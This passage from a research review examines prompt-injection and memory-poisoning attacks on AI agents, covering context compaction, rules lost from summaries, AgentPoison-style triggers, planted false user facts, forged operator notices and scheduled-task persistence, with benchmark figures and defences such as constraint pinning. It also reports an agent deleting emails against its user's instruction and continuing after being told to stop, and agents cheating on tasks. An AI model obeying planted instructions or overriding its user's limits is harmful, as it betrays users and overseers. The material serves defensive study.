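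The summary still usually attributed the false approval to the user, but it also listed the script's faults, sometimes with a note that the user's permission didn't make the script safe. The invented reasoning was easier to expose because the summariser could compare it with the real tool results and find no support for it. The summariser had no similar way to check whether the user had approved something.

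The experiment had no matching runs without the refusal. The nearest comparison is the earlier experiment's 2 of 5 runs at the same conversation size, with the line placed 75% of the way through. The scripted refusal was also more thorough than many that a real agent would produce.

One result doesn't fit the explanation well. With the fuller forgery and GPT-5.6 Luna, a keyword search found the refusal in only 1 of 5 summaries, yet the agent ran the command only once. In at least three cases, then, the search found no refusal and the agent still didn't run the command. The keyword search, which Dabirsiaghi acknowledges was unreliable for the weaker signals, may have missed some refusals, or something else in the summaries may have made the agent careful.

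The experiment also suggests that a late copy is not enough to overcome a refusal. All the planted text arrived late and it almost always failed, although *Compaction Laundering* suggests that re-fetching gets around the agent's earlier inspection. Late placement probably helps mainly when the summary omits the refusal.

An attacker might do better if compaction happened before the agent had inspected the injected text. Some harnesses may check the token count after a document arrives and before the model's next turn. If the document pushed the count over the threshold, compaction would run before the agent could refuse, and the summary would contain no refusal. This could be the main advantage of forcing a compaction, but none of these experiments tested it.

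### Making content return after truncation

Some agents drop their oldest text without summarising it. Yang and colleagues write this kind of memory, called a sliding window, as

$$M_{j+1}=\mathrm{Truncate}(M_j\oplus C_j,\ L)$$

Here $\oplus$ adds the latest session $C_j$ to the end of the memory $M_j$, and the truncation step keeps only the newest $L$ tokens. An ordinary injection enters at the new end and moves towards the old end as later sessions are added. If $L$ is 10,000 tokens and each task adds 1,000, the injection is truncated after about ten tasks. Adding more text after it only removes it sooner.

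The attack in *Zombie Agents* plants instructions for the agent to reopen the attacker's page before every action. Each visit appends a new copy of the injected text to the context window, so the text remains in context as long as the agent returns to the page before $L$ more tokens have arrived.

Yang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each agent did three tasks that led it to the attacker's page, then 20 unrelated web tasks. They repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results. They also tried four ordinary injections, including a plain command and one that told the agent to ignore its previous instructions. All four dropped out of the context once the window had filled, but the returning text was still there after each of more than 20 rounds.

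This persistence depends on the page staying online and the agent being able to open it. If someone took the page down or blocked its address, the text should disappear once enough new material had arrived. The agent's repeated visits, each of which in effect repeats the injection, would also leave a conspicuous pattern in its logs.

In a searchable memory, old entries stay in the store but may never be retrieved. Yang and colleagues therefore surround the malicious instructions with sentences on many common subjects, so that searches on unrelated topics also find them. In a database of 3,000 entries, the attack stored about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries, about 23 were malicious. But the test first gave the agent 300 tasks that exposed it to the attacker's content, far more than most attackers could expect.

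Rewriting the history before storing it greatly reduced the attack's success. When the system stored the raw history, the agent carried out the attacker's command in about 77% of rounds. The rate fell to about 12% when the system stored written reflections on each session, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Yang and colleagues think the rewriting sometimes discarded the long injected instructions as noise. They describe these storage methods as ways of filling a searchable memory, so the figures don't show how well the returning text would survive in a sliding window that also summarised.

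Dabirsiaghi's false approval survived summarisation far more reliably, probably because it was a short statement of the kind the summariser was instructed to record. Rewriting may protect well against a long list of strange commands but very little against a plausible user preference.

Even the lower rates could matter over time because they apply to each round. If rounds were independent, an attacker with a 3% success rate would have about a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 rounds, and an attacker with a 15% rate would have about a 96% chance. The true chances are probably lower because the rounds in a run share memory, and a model that ignores an entry once may well ignore it again.

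## Resets that delete the system's rules

An attack may succeed if a summary leaves out a rule, even if nothing false is added. Suppose a company tells its assistant never to email anyone outside the company. If compaction drops that rule, the assistant may send a confidential contract to an outsider, just as it might after reading a false approval. A filter that searches the summary for harmful text would not detect the missing rule.

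Rules can disappear without any attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The agent then began deleting emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives the same explanation, but bases it only on Yue's account. The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she had told it several times to stop.

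### Violations before and after compaction

The email rule comes from one of nine tasks in the benchmark that Chen built for *Governance Decay*. In each task, the conversation contains a rule, then a stretch of ordinary work, and then a request for something the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's tool call, for example by looking at the address on an email, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

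Five tasks use company rules that forbid otherwise normal actions, such as emailing an outsider or spending more than $100. The other four use general safety norms that models often follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. Chen ran each task three times on seven models under seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes. The table shows how often agents broke the rule in three of those conditions, with 27 runs per model in each.

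| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% |

No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. Nearly all of the increase came from the company rules. Violations of those rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the safety norms. On the email task, violations rose by 62 points. A model has reasons from its training not to disclose a customer's personal data, but it can learn about one company's email rule only from its context.

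DeepSeek and Kimi broke rules more often after compaction than when they had been given no rules. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal while leaving out the rule. With 27 runs per cell, the difference could also be due to chance.

The rates depend heavily on the word limit on the summary, and the main tests used a tight limit. When Chen varied the limit, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words, and agents broke the rule in 7% of all runs. With a limit of 15 words, 23% of rules survived and the violation rate rose to 28%.

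The effect of compaction also depends on where the rule is. In a test with three models and the five company rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness did not compact. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

### Whether the lost rule causes the violation

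Chen had a language model check whether the rule survived in 405 summaries from five of the models, including some from runs with attacks. It survived in 90 summaries, and the models never broke the rule in those runs. They broke it in 38% of the 315 runs whose summaries had lost the rule.

This comparison alone could mislead, because a rule might survive more often in tasks where agents behave well anyway. A further test on GLM-5.1 avoided this problem by varying only whether the summary included the rule. GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in 0% when it was put back. GLM also followed the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so that length alone didn't cause the failure.

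Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company rules and 15 runs for each pair. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main test came mostly from its summaries. When another model wrote the summary, GLM broke the rule in about half of runs. In Chen's table, changing the summariser moves the average violation rate between 9% and 60%, while changing the acting model moves it between 29% and 55%. These figures only partly support Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not the agent. A cautious agent still reduces violations after the summary drops the rule, though less than a summary that keeps it.

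### Lost rules in other studies

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated Yue's situation with an invented inbox. The agent deleted nothing without permission in 100 sessions before compaction, but made unauthorised deletions in 30 of those sessions afterwards. The instruction not to delete without permission survived in 25 of the summaries. Unauthorised deletions occurred in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 (37%) of the 75 that lost the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction straight after compaction, unauthorised deletions still occurred in 13 sessions.

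The same researchers placed 15 kinds of user instruction in long conversations and found that only 17% survived on average. They built many of these conversations by joining shorter ones on similar topics, so the results may not hold for a single real session. But with 126 real requirements from software projects, the best method kept only 28.6%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found smaller losses in real coding sessions. They examined 44 sessions from Claude Code users and extracted 269 requirements that the users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. The losses were uneven:

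- 6.2% of requirements about what to build
- 35.9% of instructions about how to work
- 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone

This probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Requirements about what to build were the largest group in the real sessions, and an agent can often recover these from the files it has already written. The email rule is an instruction about what not to do, and such instructions may exist only in the conversation.

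Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. The loss varied widely between models, averaging 2.73 rules for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

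However, the agents that cheated had started before their first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead be why the rules are missing, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a missing rule does not always lead to a violation. No agent proposed a forbidden action in 90 runs with five models, including the 20 runs where the rule was missing or damaged. However, 20 runs are too few to rule out a violation rate of up to about 14% in such cases. The final request was also neutral, such as to finish the maintenance work, whereas the requests in Chen's benchmark are for the forbidden action itself. In addition, the tool descriptions contained hints of the rule in every run. Losing an email rule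 is therefore most dangerous when someone later asks the agent to email an outsider and nothing else in the context suggests a problem.

Santos-Grueiro also replayed recorded agent sessions while reducing the space available for their history. The agents never lost rules that were in protected system instructions. When the rule was an ordinary early message, one version of AutoGen, a Microsoft agent framework, dropped it in every case before the history filled the space. Two versions of OpenHands kept it until the space was full and then always dropped or weakened it. The original sessions had never used more than about 11% of their space, so the replay doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

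### How much an attacker adds

In what Chen calls a compaction-eviction attack, an outsider who controls only material the agent reads, such as a web page, tries to make the summariser drop the rule. One version adds a lot of harmless-looking text that competes with the rule for space. The other adds a short instruction for the summariser to leave the rule out.

Neither version of the attack made agents break the rule more often overall. They broke it in 26% of runs with the bulk text and 28% with the instruction, compared with 30% after compaction without an attack. The benchmark always compacted the context, so the bulk text could only crowd the rule out, not force a reset.

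The models differed in ways the averages don't show. GLM never broke a rule after ordinary compaction but did so in 22% of runs with the planted instruction. Gemini's rate rose from 4% to 19% with the bulk text but fell to 0% with the instruction. Claude's fell from 19% to 0% with either attack. GLM's increase has a p-value of about 0.02, but it is one of fourteen comparisons between an attack and ordinary compaction, so it isn't strong evidence by itself.

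Chen then tried several wordings of the instruction on three models and kept the most effective wording for each model. The table compares the results on the five company rules. The first row comes from the runs in the summariser-swapping experiment in which one model did both jobs.

| Text added by the attacker | DeepSeek | GLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 7% | 47% |
| Bulk document without an instruction | 85% | 40% | 40% |
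| Original instruction | 95% | 55% | 0% |
| Most effective instruction | 100% | 85% | 65% |

GLM is better evidence of an added threat than Claude or DeepSeek. Its summaries usually kept the rule, and the attack raised violations from 7% to 85%. Claude shows the most striking difference between the two instructions, from 0% to 65%, but it had already broken 47% of these rules without an attacker, so the attack may have added less than 20 points. DeepSeek's violation rate had almost no room to rise.

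Choosing the best of several wordings after seeing the results also exaggerates the rates somewhat. But a model that ignores one planted instruction may follow another, so a single fixed attack is a poor test of safety. An attacker may gain little by interfering with the summary if the model often loses rules anyway.

### What a short summary can't guarantee

A better prompt might save more rules, but it can't guarantee that a short summary will answer every later question. *Context Compaction Theory* shows why by treating compaction as a message from one person to another. Alice has the full conversation and sends Bob a summary of at most $B$ bits. Bob must then use only the summary to answer a question that Alice didn't know in advance.

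The smallest $B$ that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen level equals the problem's one-way communication complexity, which is the length of the shortest message that would let him stay below that level. Computer scientists have already worked out this length for many types of question.

Suppose the email rule has exceptions, and the conversation lists $N$ approved outside addresses from $U$ possible ones. To decide correctly about any address that comes up later, the agent needs a summary that identifies the whole list. This takes at least

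$$\log_2\binom{U}{N}\ \geq\ N\log_2\frac{U}{N}$$

bits. For 1,000 approved addresses out of a million, the minimum is about 10,000 bits. A more capable model can't get around this limit, because the missing information isn't in the summary.

Real summaries can do much worse than the limit requires. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and compacted it with Anthropic's service, telling the model that later questions would only ask whether an address was on the list. In three trials, the model answered 50.5% to 55.5% of those questions wrongly, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure designed for such questions, would have been wrong about a third of the time if it were the same size as the summary. With the full list in its context, the model answered 2% wrongly.

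A long list of addresses is much harder to fit in a summary than a one-sentence rule, so the theory doesn't explain why summarisers drop the basic email rule. It does show that a summariser can't prepare for every possible question, so someone has to decide in advance what the summary must keep. The proof covers a single compaction, but later ones can only discard more. It also assumes that whoever chooses the question hasn't seen the summary, but some attackers may have.

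### Keeping rules outside the summary

In constraint pinning, the harness copies the rules into a separate store that the summariser can't change before compaction starts. After every compaction, it puts the rules back into the context word for word and checks that they are there. In Chen's tests, the pinned text took up about 47 tokens.

With pinning, all seven models had a violation rate of 0%, both after ordinary compaction and under the two original attacks. Chen also tested whether pinning would make agents too cautious, using seven permitted actions such as emailing a colleague inside the company. Three models completed 99% of these with pinning, compared with 90% when the rule was in the uncompacted context. The pinned rule may have been easier to apply because it stood apart from the rest of the conversation.

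Marking outside material as untrusted left the violation rate about the same as with no defence, at 43% after ordinary compaction and 45% under attack, because the warning can't restore a rule that the summary no longer contains.

The harness must find the rules before it can pin them, and Chen's method works only for rules it can quote. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang and colleagues tested a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The list contained between 90% and 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation. Reading only the user's messages should also keep planted rules off the list, as long as the harness still knows which messages came from the user.

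The rules also have to fit in the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases where that space was small. In 25 of them, simple pinning left out part of the active rules and let the agent continue. Adding a check before each model call stopped the agent in all 25 cases. This is safer, but the agent then won't work until someone shortens the rules or finds more space.

A model can ignore a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured this in conversations where nothing deleted the rules. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of responses at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline. These were formatting rules, and a model may follow a ban on emailing outsiders more reliably.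 But the conversations reached about 35,000 tokens, far longer than Chen's 5,900-token test, so Chen's result doesn't rule out a similar decline in long sessions. Repeating the rules restored compliance in Gamage's tests, which is another reason to put them back after each compaction.

Chen also found an attack that can defeat pinning. The attacker plants a fake notice from the operator, the company that runs the assistant, saying that a new policy replaces the pinned rules. When this notice was among the recent messages not yet summarised, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of runs. Labelling the rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced the rate only to 10%. A similar notice that arrived as tool output and was summarised worked in 2% of runs.

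The model cannot reliably tell a real notice from a forged one when both are text in its context. Chen therefore recommends a separate channel for the operator's changes. If the company decided to let the assistant email one outside law firm, an administrator would change the pinned rule in the harness's settings, and the harness would ignore any attempt to change it through a message in the conversation.

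## From stored entry to later action

A false memory entry affects a later action only if the harness puts it into the context of a later session, the model treats it as true, and the task calls for using it. Suppose an assistant has stored the false claim that its user always books with a certain hotel chain. The claim has no effect while she asks about invoices. Even when she asks for a hotel, it may have no effect if the memory search returns other entries or the assistant checks her past bookings first.

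In *MemoryDojo*, the benchmark of five memory systems, Yang and colleagues found that Graphiti, which turns conversations into a network of facts, stored at least part of the planted text in 98% of runs but returned it in only 33% of later tasks. In one run, Graphiti stored the attacker's instruction word for word, but the facts it returned left the instruction out. In another test, with GPT-5.4-mini as the model, Graphiti returned the planted text in 38% of later tasks, but the agent obeyed it in only 0.3%.

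A model is also less likely to rely on a false memory if it can check the facts. In the Stanford course project *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant memories that a search would rank highly. The agent often had the false memory in its context and still gave the true value, which it could look up with a tool.

### Loaded memory and searched memory

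Some harnesses, such as Hermes, load their saved memory into every session, so a saved entry is always in the context. Others store far more than the context window can hold and search their memory for entries that match the current request.

Most of these searches compare embeddings. The list of numbers that an embedding model $E$ produces for a text works like a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The system compares a query $q$ with a stored entry $m$ by the angle between them:

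$$\mathrm{sim}(q,m)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(m)}{\|E(q)\|\,\|E(m)\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Top-k retrieval returns the $k$ entries with the highest scores.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and the user asks for a hotel. Her travel budget scores 0.71, a note that she likes quiet rooms 0.66, a past trip 0.64 and the false claim about the hotel chain 0.61. The search doesn't return the false claim, although it's relevant. It would if $k$ were 4, or if she had no past trip on record. An attacker's entry therefore has to outscore enough of the other entries to rank in the top $k$, which is why legitimate records about the victim weakened MINJA so much.

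Real systems often add to this basic search. Memora, another of the five systems, follows links from a returned fact to the conversation it came from, so retrieving a harmless fact can also retrieve planted text. Letta searches its archive and also keeps a small block of core memory in the context at all times.

### AgentPoison and the search for a trigger

The first well-known attack on this kind of search changes the query as well as the memory. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted examples that an agent would retrieve only when a query contained a short trigger phrase. One target was a driving agent that consults past situations. If its instruction contained the trigger, it would retrieve the attacker's examples, which all ended in a sudden stop.

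Let $x$ be the trigger, $q\oplus x$ a question with the trigger inserted, $D_x$ the memory including the planted examples, and $R_k$ the search that returns $k$ of them. The attacker wants the model to produce the action $a$ as often as possible:

$$\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(q\oplus x,\ R_k(q\oplus x,\,D_x))=a\big)\Big]$$

The agent should also behave normally when the trigger is absent, so that nobody notices the attack. Optimising both aims directly is difficult, so the researchers replaced them with an easier problem:

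$$\min_x\ L_{\text{uni}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(x)\leq\eta_{\text{tar}},\quad L_{\text{coh}}(x)\leq\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

The first two terms concern retrieval. For sample questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$ and $N$ points $c_1,\dots,c_N$ that represent the ordinary memories, they are

$$L_{\text{uni}}(x)=-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|E(q_j\oplus x)-c_i\|,\qquad L_{\text{cpt}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|E(q_j\oplus x)-\mu_x\|$$

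where $\mu_x$ is the average embedding of the questions with the trigger. Lowering $L_{\text{uni}}$ moves these questions away from ordinary memories. Lowering $L_{\text{cpt}}$ brings them together, so any question with the trigger lands near the planted examples. *MemPoison* later used two quantities with the same purposes.

The two limits cap $L_{\text{tar}}$, which is low when the model is likely to produce the attacker's action, and $L_{\text{coh}}$, which is low when the text is natural as measured by a small language model. The algorithm starts with phrases related to the agent's work and replaces one token at a time, keeping changes that lower the retrieval terms and stay within the limits as far as possible.

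The researchers tested three agents, each with two language models and two types of embedding model. The percentages in the last three columns are averages over the four combinations.

| Agent | Ordinary entries | Planted entries | Planted share | Retrieved | Target action after retrieval | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
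| Medical records | 700 | 2 | 0.29% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

Retrieval counted as a success only if every example returned was the attacker's. Across all twelve combinations, this happened for 81.2% of questions with the trigger. The agent then produced the target action in 59.4% of cases, and the final effect, such as a collision, occurred at an overall rate of 62.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than one percentage point on average. Even with a single planted entry, the retrieval rate averaged 62%.

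The abstract describes the results too favourably. It gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but that figure matches how often planted entries were retrieved, not how often they had the final effect. It also puts the share of planted entries below 0.1%, which is wrong for the medical agent.

The final-effect rate of 62.6% isn't a reliable measure of how often the whole attack worked as planned. In one combination with the medical agent and Llama 3, retrieval succeeded for 96.7% of questions and the target action followed in only 7.7% of those cases, yet the final effect occurred in 68.9%, so most of these final effects must have happened without the target action.

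AgentPoison also makes the strong assumptions that the attacker can write to the memory, has full access to an embedding model and can somehow get the trigger into the victim's question. But the triggers transferred well to other embedding models, including one from OpenAI that outsiders can use but not inspect.

Later attacks removed these assumptions one at a time. Dong and colleagues poisoned memory through ordinary queries, without write access. *MemoryGraft* (2025) needs no trigger, because it plants false records of successful tasks that an agent may retrieve when doing similar work. Wang and colleagues designed triggers that survive rewriting by the memory system. When they removed the term in their objective that groups texts containing the trigger, memory systems still stored the entry at a high rate, but retrieval and attack success fell sharply.

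### False facts about the user

An attacker who doesn't control the user's question can instead adapt the entry to questions she is likely to ask. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, did this with false facts about the user, such as a preference for one brand of drink or a wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain site. Starting with a false fact, a language model proposes rewordings $m$ that keep its meaning and selects the one with the highest average similarity to $n$ likely questions:

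$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(q_i,m)$$

The attacker hides the false fact in a document that the user gives to the assistant. A reusable block of text around the fact gets the assistant to store it. Two language models developed this block: one proposed versions, and the other explained why they had failed. The attacker can't see the user's memory or later conversations.

Storage rates varied widely between models. Across 700 combinations of documents and false facts, GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. GPT-5.4's rate was above 97%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false facts meant to affect an agent's actions.

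Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later steps separately, because a model that rarely stores anything would leave too few cases to study. They took 400 of the false facts and started a new conversation for each, without the original document. Half the tests were conversations of three to six turns, and half were tasks in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

The researchers also combined the steps to estimate how often the whole attack would work. With an external memory system such as Mem0 and a single planted fact, the attack had its intended effect in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversations, depending on the model. For agents doing tasks closely related to the false fact, the rate reached 66%.

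The study's best-known result is that false memories led agents to take the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of cases. But the study describes this range inconsistently. The paper's abstract applies it to retrieved memories, the conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* applies it to stored memories, and the paper's introduction gives it as a retrieval rate. The difference is large. If a system retrieved half of its stored entries and acted on 80% of those, it would have acted on only 40% of what it stored. The combined rates are therefore a more reliable measure of the danger.

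### When a model stores an instruction but doesn't act on it

A model might store a malicious instruction and later refuse to follow it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested this with an office agent that could search three documents, save facts to memory and send email. Two of the documents came from the attacker. One was a fake compliance memo that required staff to forward outgoing email to an outside auditor, whose address belonged to the attacker. The other listed the same address as a monitoring contact.

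Each run had four sessions, and the agent's conversation history was empty at the start of each session. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it found. The next two had unrelated tasks. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeded if the agent emailed the attacker, or sent the sensitive document's contents to anyone else without authorization, but not if it only drafted a message.

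This design deliberately makes the early steps easy. The user asks the agent to save rules, and with only three documents there is almost no competition in the search. In a larger experiment with the same design, 7,536 of 7,816 searches requested at least three documents and so returned all three. The results are therefore most useful as evidence about the last step.

Leong ran this test on 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with ten runs for most models and 40 for four of them. Seven models sent the email to the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, another 11 did so less often, and 11 never did. Newer models weren't always safer. GPT-5 sent the email in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 10. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the instruction.

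GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to store the instruction without acting on it, and no attack succeeded in 40 runs of each model. However, they had sent hardly any email, because the user had asked only for a draft. In a follow-up, Leong supplied the text of the email and asked the agent to send it. GPT-5.4 then included the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

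The task therefore explains why GPT-5.4 did not act on the stored instruction, rather than any resistance by the model. The other two models may have some real resistance, but the follow-up was small and exploratory. A memory that looks inactive may still affect a model's actions if a later request triggers it.

The larger experiment had 5,040 runs on nine open models. Leong compared six defences with no defence, with and without the attack, and ran each combination 40 times:

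$$9\times 7\times 2\times 40=5{,}040$$

Leong selected the nine models because they stored the instruction in every attack run. Removing the tool that reads a memory's contents reduced the attack rate to 0% for eight of them. The agents could still search the attacker's documents, so the drop is good evidence that they had been acting on the stored entry. The ninth model's rate rose from 0% to 100%, but the increase didn't recur after a restart.

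In a separate test on hosted models from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, three models got around the missing tool by finding the attacker's documents again. They sent the email in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. An attack can therefore appear to persist through memory when the agent has actually reread the original text.

### Memory files and scheduled tasks after the attacker has left

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which the outside text appears only once. Unlike the attack in *Zombie Agents*, these attacks don't bring the agent back to the attacker's page. Their benchmark, CarryoverBench, uses Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant that keeps two files between sessions.

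The first is a memory file, which the harness puts into the system prompt at every turn with an instruction to apply saved preferences without asking for confirmation. The second is a list of scheduled tasks. By default, the harness wakes the agent every 30 minutes and prompts it to carry out whatever is on the list. A planted task could therefore run up to 48 times a day with nobody present.

The benchmark has 101 attacks in everyday work such as email, banking and travel booking. Of these, 35 are meant to make the agent obey the planted text in the same session, 30 to add a scheduled task, and 36 to change the memory file. After each scheduled-task or memory attack, the researchers ran five new sessions. The sessions after scheduled-task attacks had no user request, while those after memory attacks repeated one ordinary question on a related subject. A program checked the agent's tool calls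 for the attacker's address.

The table shows how many of the 30 scheduled-task attacks and 36 memory attacks got the agent to store the attacker's text, and how many got it to act on that text in the first and fifth sessions afterward.

| Model | Scheduled task stored (of 30) | First session | Fifth session | Memory entry stored (of 36) | First session | Fifth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
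| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 11 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 | 24 | 16 | 15 |

Once a model had stored the text, it usually acted on it. Xu and colleagues conclude that getting the text stored is the main obstacle for an attacker, and that the later step of acting on it adds little protection. The evidence for this is good for Qwen and Gemini but thin for the safer models, because they stored so few entries. GPT-5.4 stored only one scheduled task and three memory entries, and Claude stored three scheduled tasks and eight memory entries.

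GLM-5 is the main exception, acting on fewer than half of its stored memory entries. It never questioned the memory file, but it often asked the user to confirm before sending data to an address that looked external, and took no action without an answer.

Nanobot's own instructions probably account for part of the high rates, because they tell the model to treat both files as authoritative. The researchers repeated the 36 memory attacks on Hermes with four of the models. Qwen acted on the planted text in at least one session in 52.8% of attacks on Nanobot and 27.8% on Hermes. The rate fell from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude, from 8.3% to 2.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 11.1% to 8.3% for GLM-5. The two harnesses differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show why the rates were lower on Hermes.

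Xu and colleagues also found no measurable decay over the five sessions. For scheduled tasks, the rates for Gemini, GLM and Qwen fell by only one or two attacks out of 30. A stronger reason for caution is that each session was almost the same test. The stored files stayed in place, the user asked the same question, and no new memories competed with the planted one. The researchers treat the rates for memory entries as an upper bound, because most of a real user's questions would be unrelated to the planted entry.

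### How the effect changes over many sessions

*MemoryDojo* provides a better test of long-term use, because the agent keeps doing new tasks and storing new memories. Each of its 155 task sequences contains 3 to 60 tasks. In 93 of them, all the tasks come from one area, such as banking or travel. Another 31 mix four areas, and the remaining 31 add about 48 ordinary conversations before the tasks begin. The planted text normally appears once, in a tool result during the first task. The attacker's aims include a $10 transfer and a recommendation for a particular hotel.

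The first table covers sequences within one area. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers hadn't optimised the planted text for the memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Attacker's aim met in later tasks | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
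| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four systems stored the text almost equally often, but the later effects differed widely. Letta's rates in the last two columns are nearly equal, which suggests that the attack either failed completely or affected almost every later task in a run. This fits Letta's design, since an entry in its core memory is present every time. With A-Mem, the attack affected many more runs but only some of the tasks in each.

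Planted text can also spread within one memory. If the agent retrieves an instruction and obeys it, the memory system may store a record of that action as a new entry. With A-Mem, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved planted text retrieved these later entries, with or without the original. The share rose to about 63% when the researchers optimised the text. Deleting the original entry would leave the later ones in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make a false instruction look like an established practice.

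Other memories push in the opposite direction. In the sequences that mixed four areas, the attack's effect faded with distance for every system except Letta, where the agent still met the attacker's aim in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after the planted text. The 48 earlier conversations weakened the attack much further:

| Memory system | Retrieved in later tasks | Attacker's aim met in later tasks | Runs affected at least once |
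|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Letta went from showing the most lasting effect to showing none. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta puts into its core memory. An always-loaded block may therefore protect users with a long history but expose new ones.

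A low success rate per task can add up over a run. In Memora, the agent met the attacker's aim in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.2% of runs. A single success may be enough if the attacker's aim is a bank transfer.

These results also explain why CarryoverBench found so little decay. An entry in a file that never changes should keep working, whereas an entry in a searched memory can be outranked by entries the system stores later.

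### Why single-session tests miss these effects

Many prompt injection tests end with the session in which the agent reads the attacker's text. *MemoryDojo* measured what such a test would have found. The next table shows results for text that the researchers optimised for each memory system, again with GPT-5.6 Luna and tasks from one area.

| Memory system | Aim met in the first session | Aim met in later tasks | Runs affected later |
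|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
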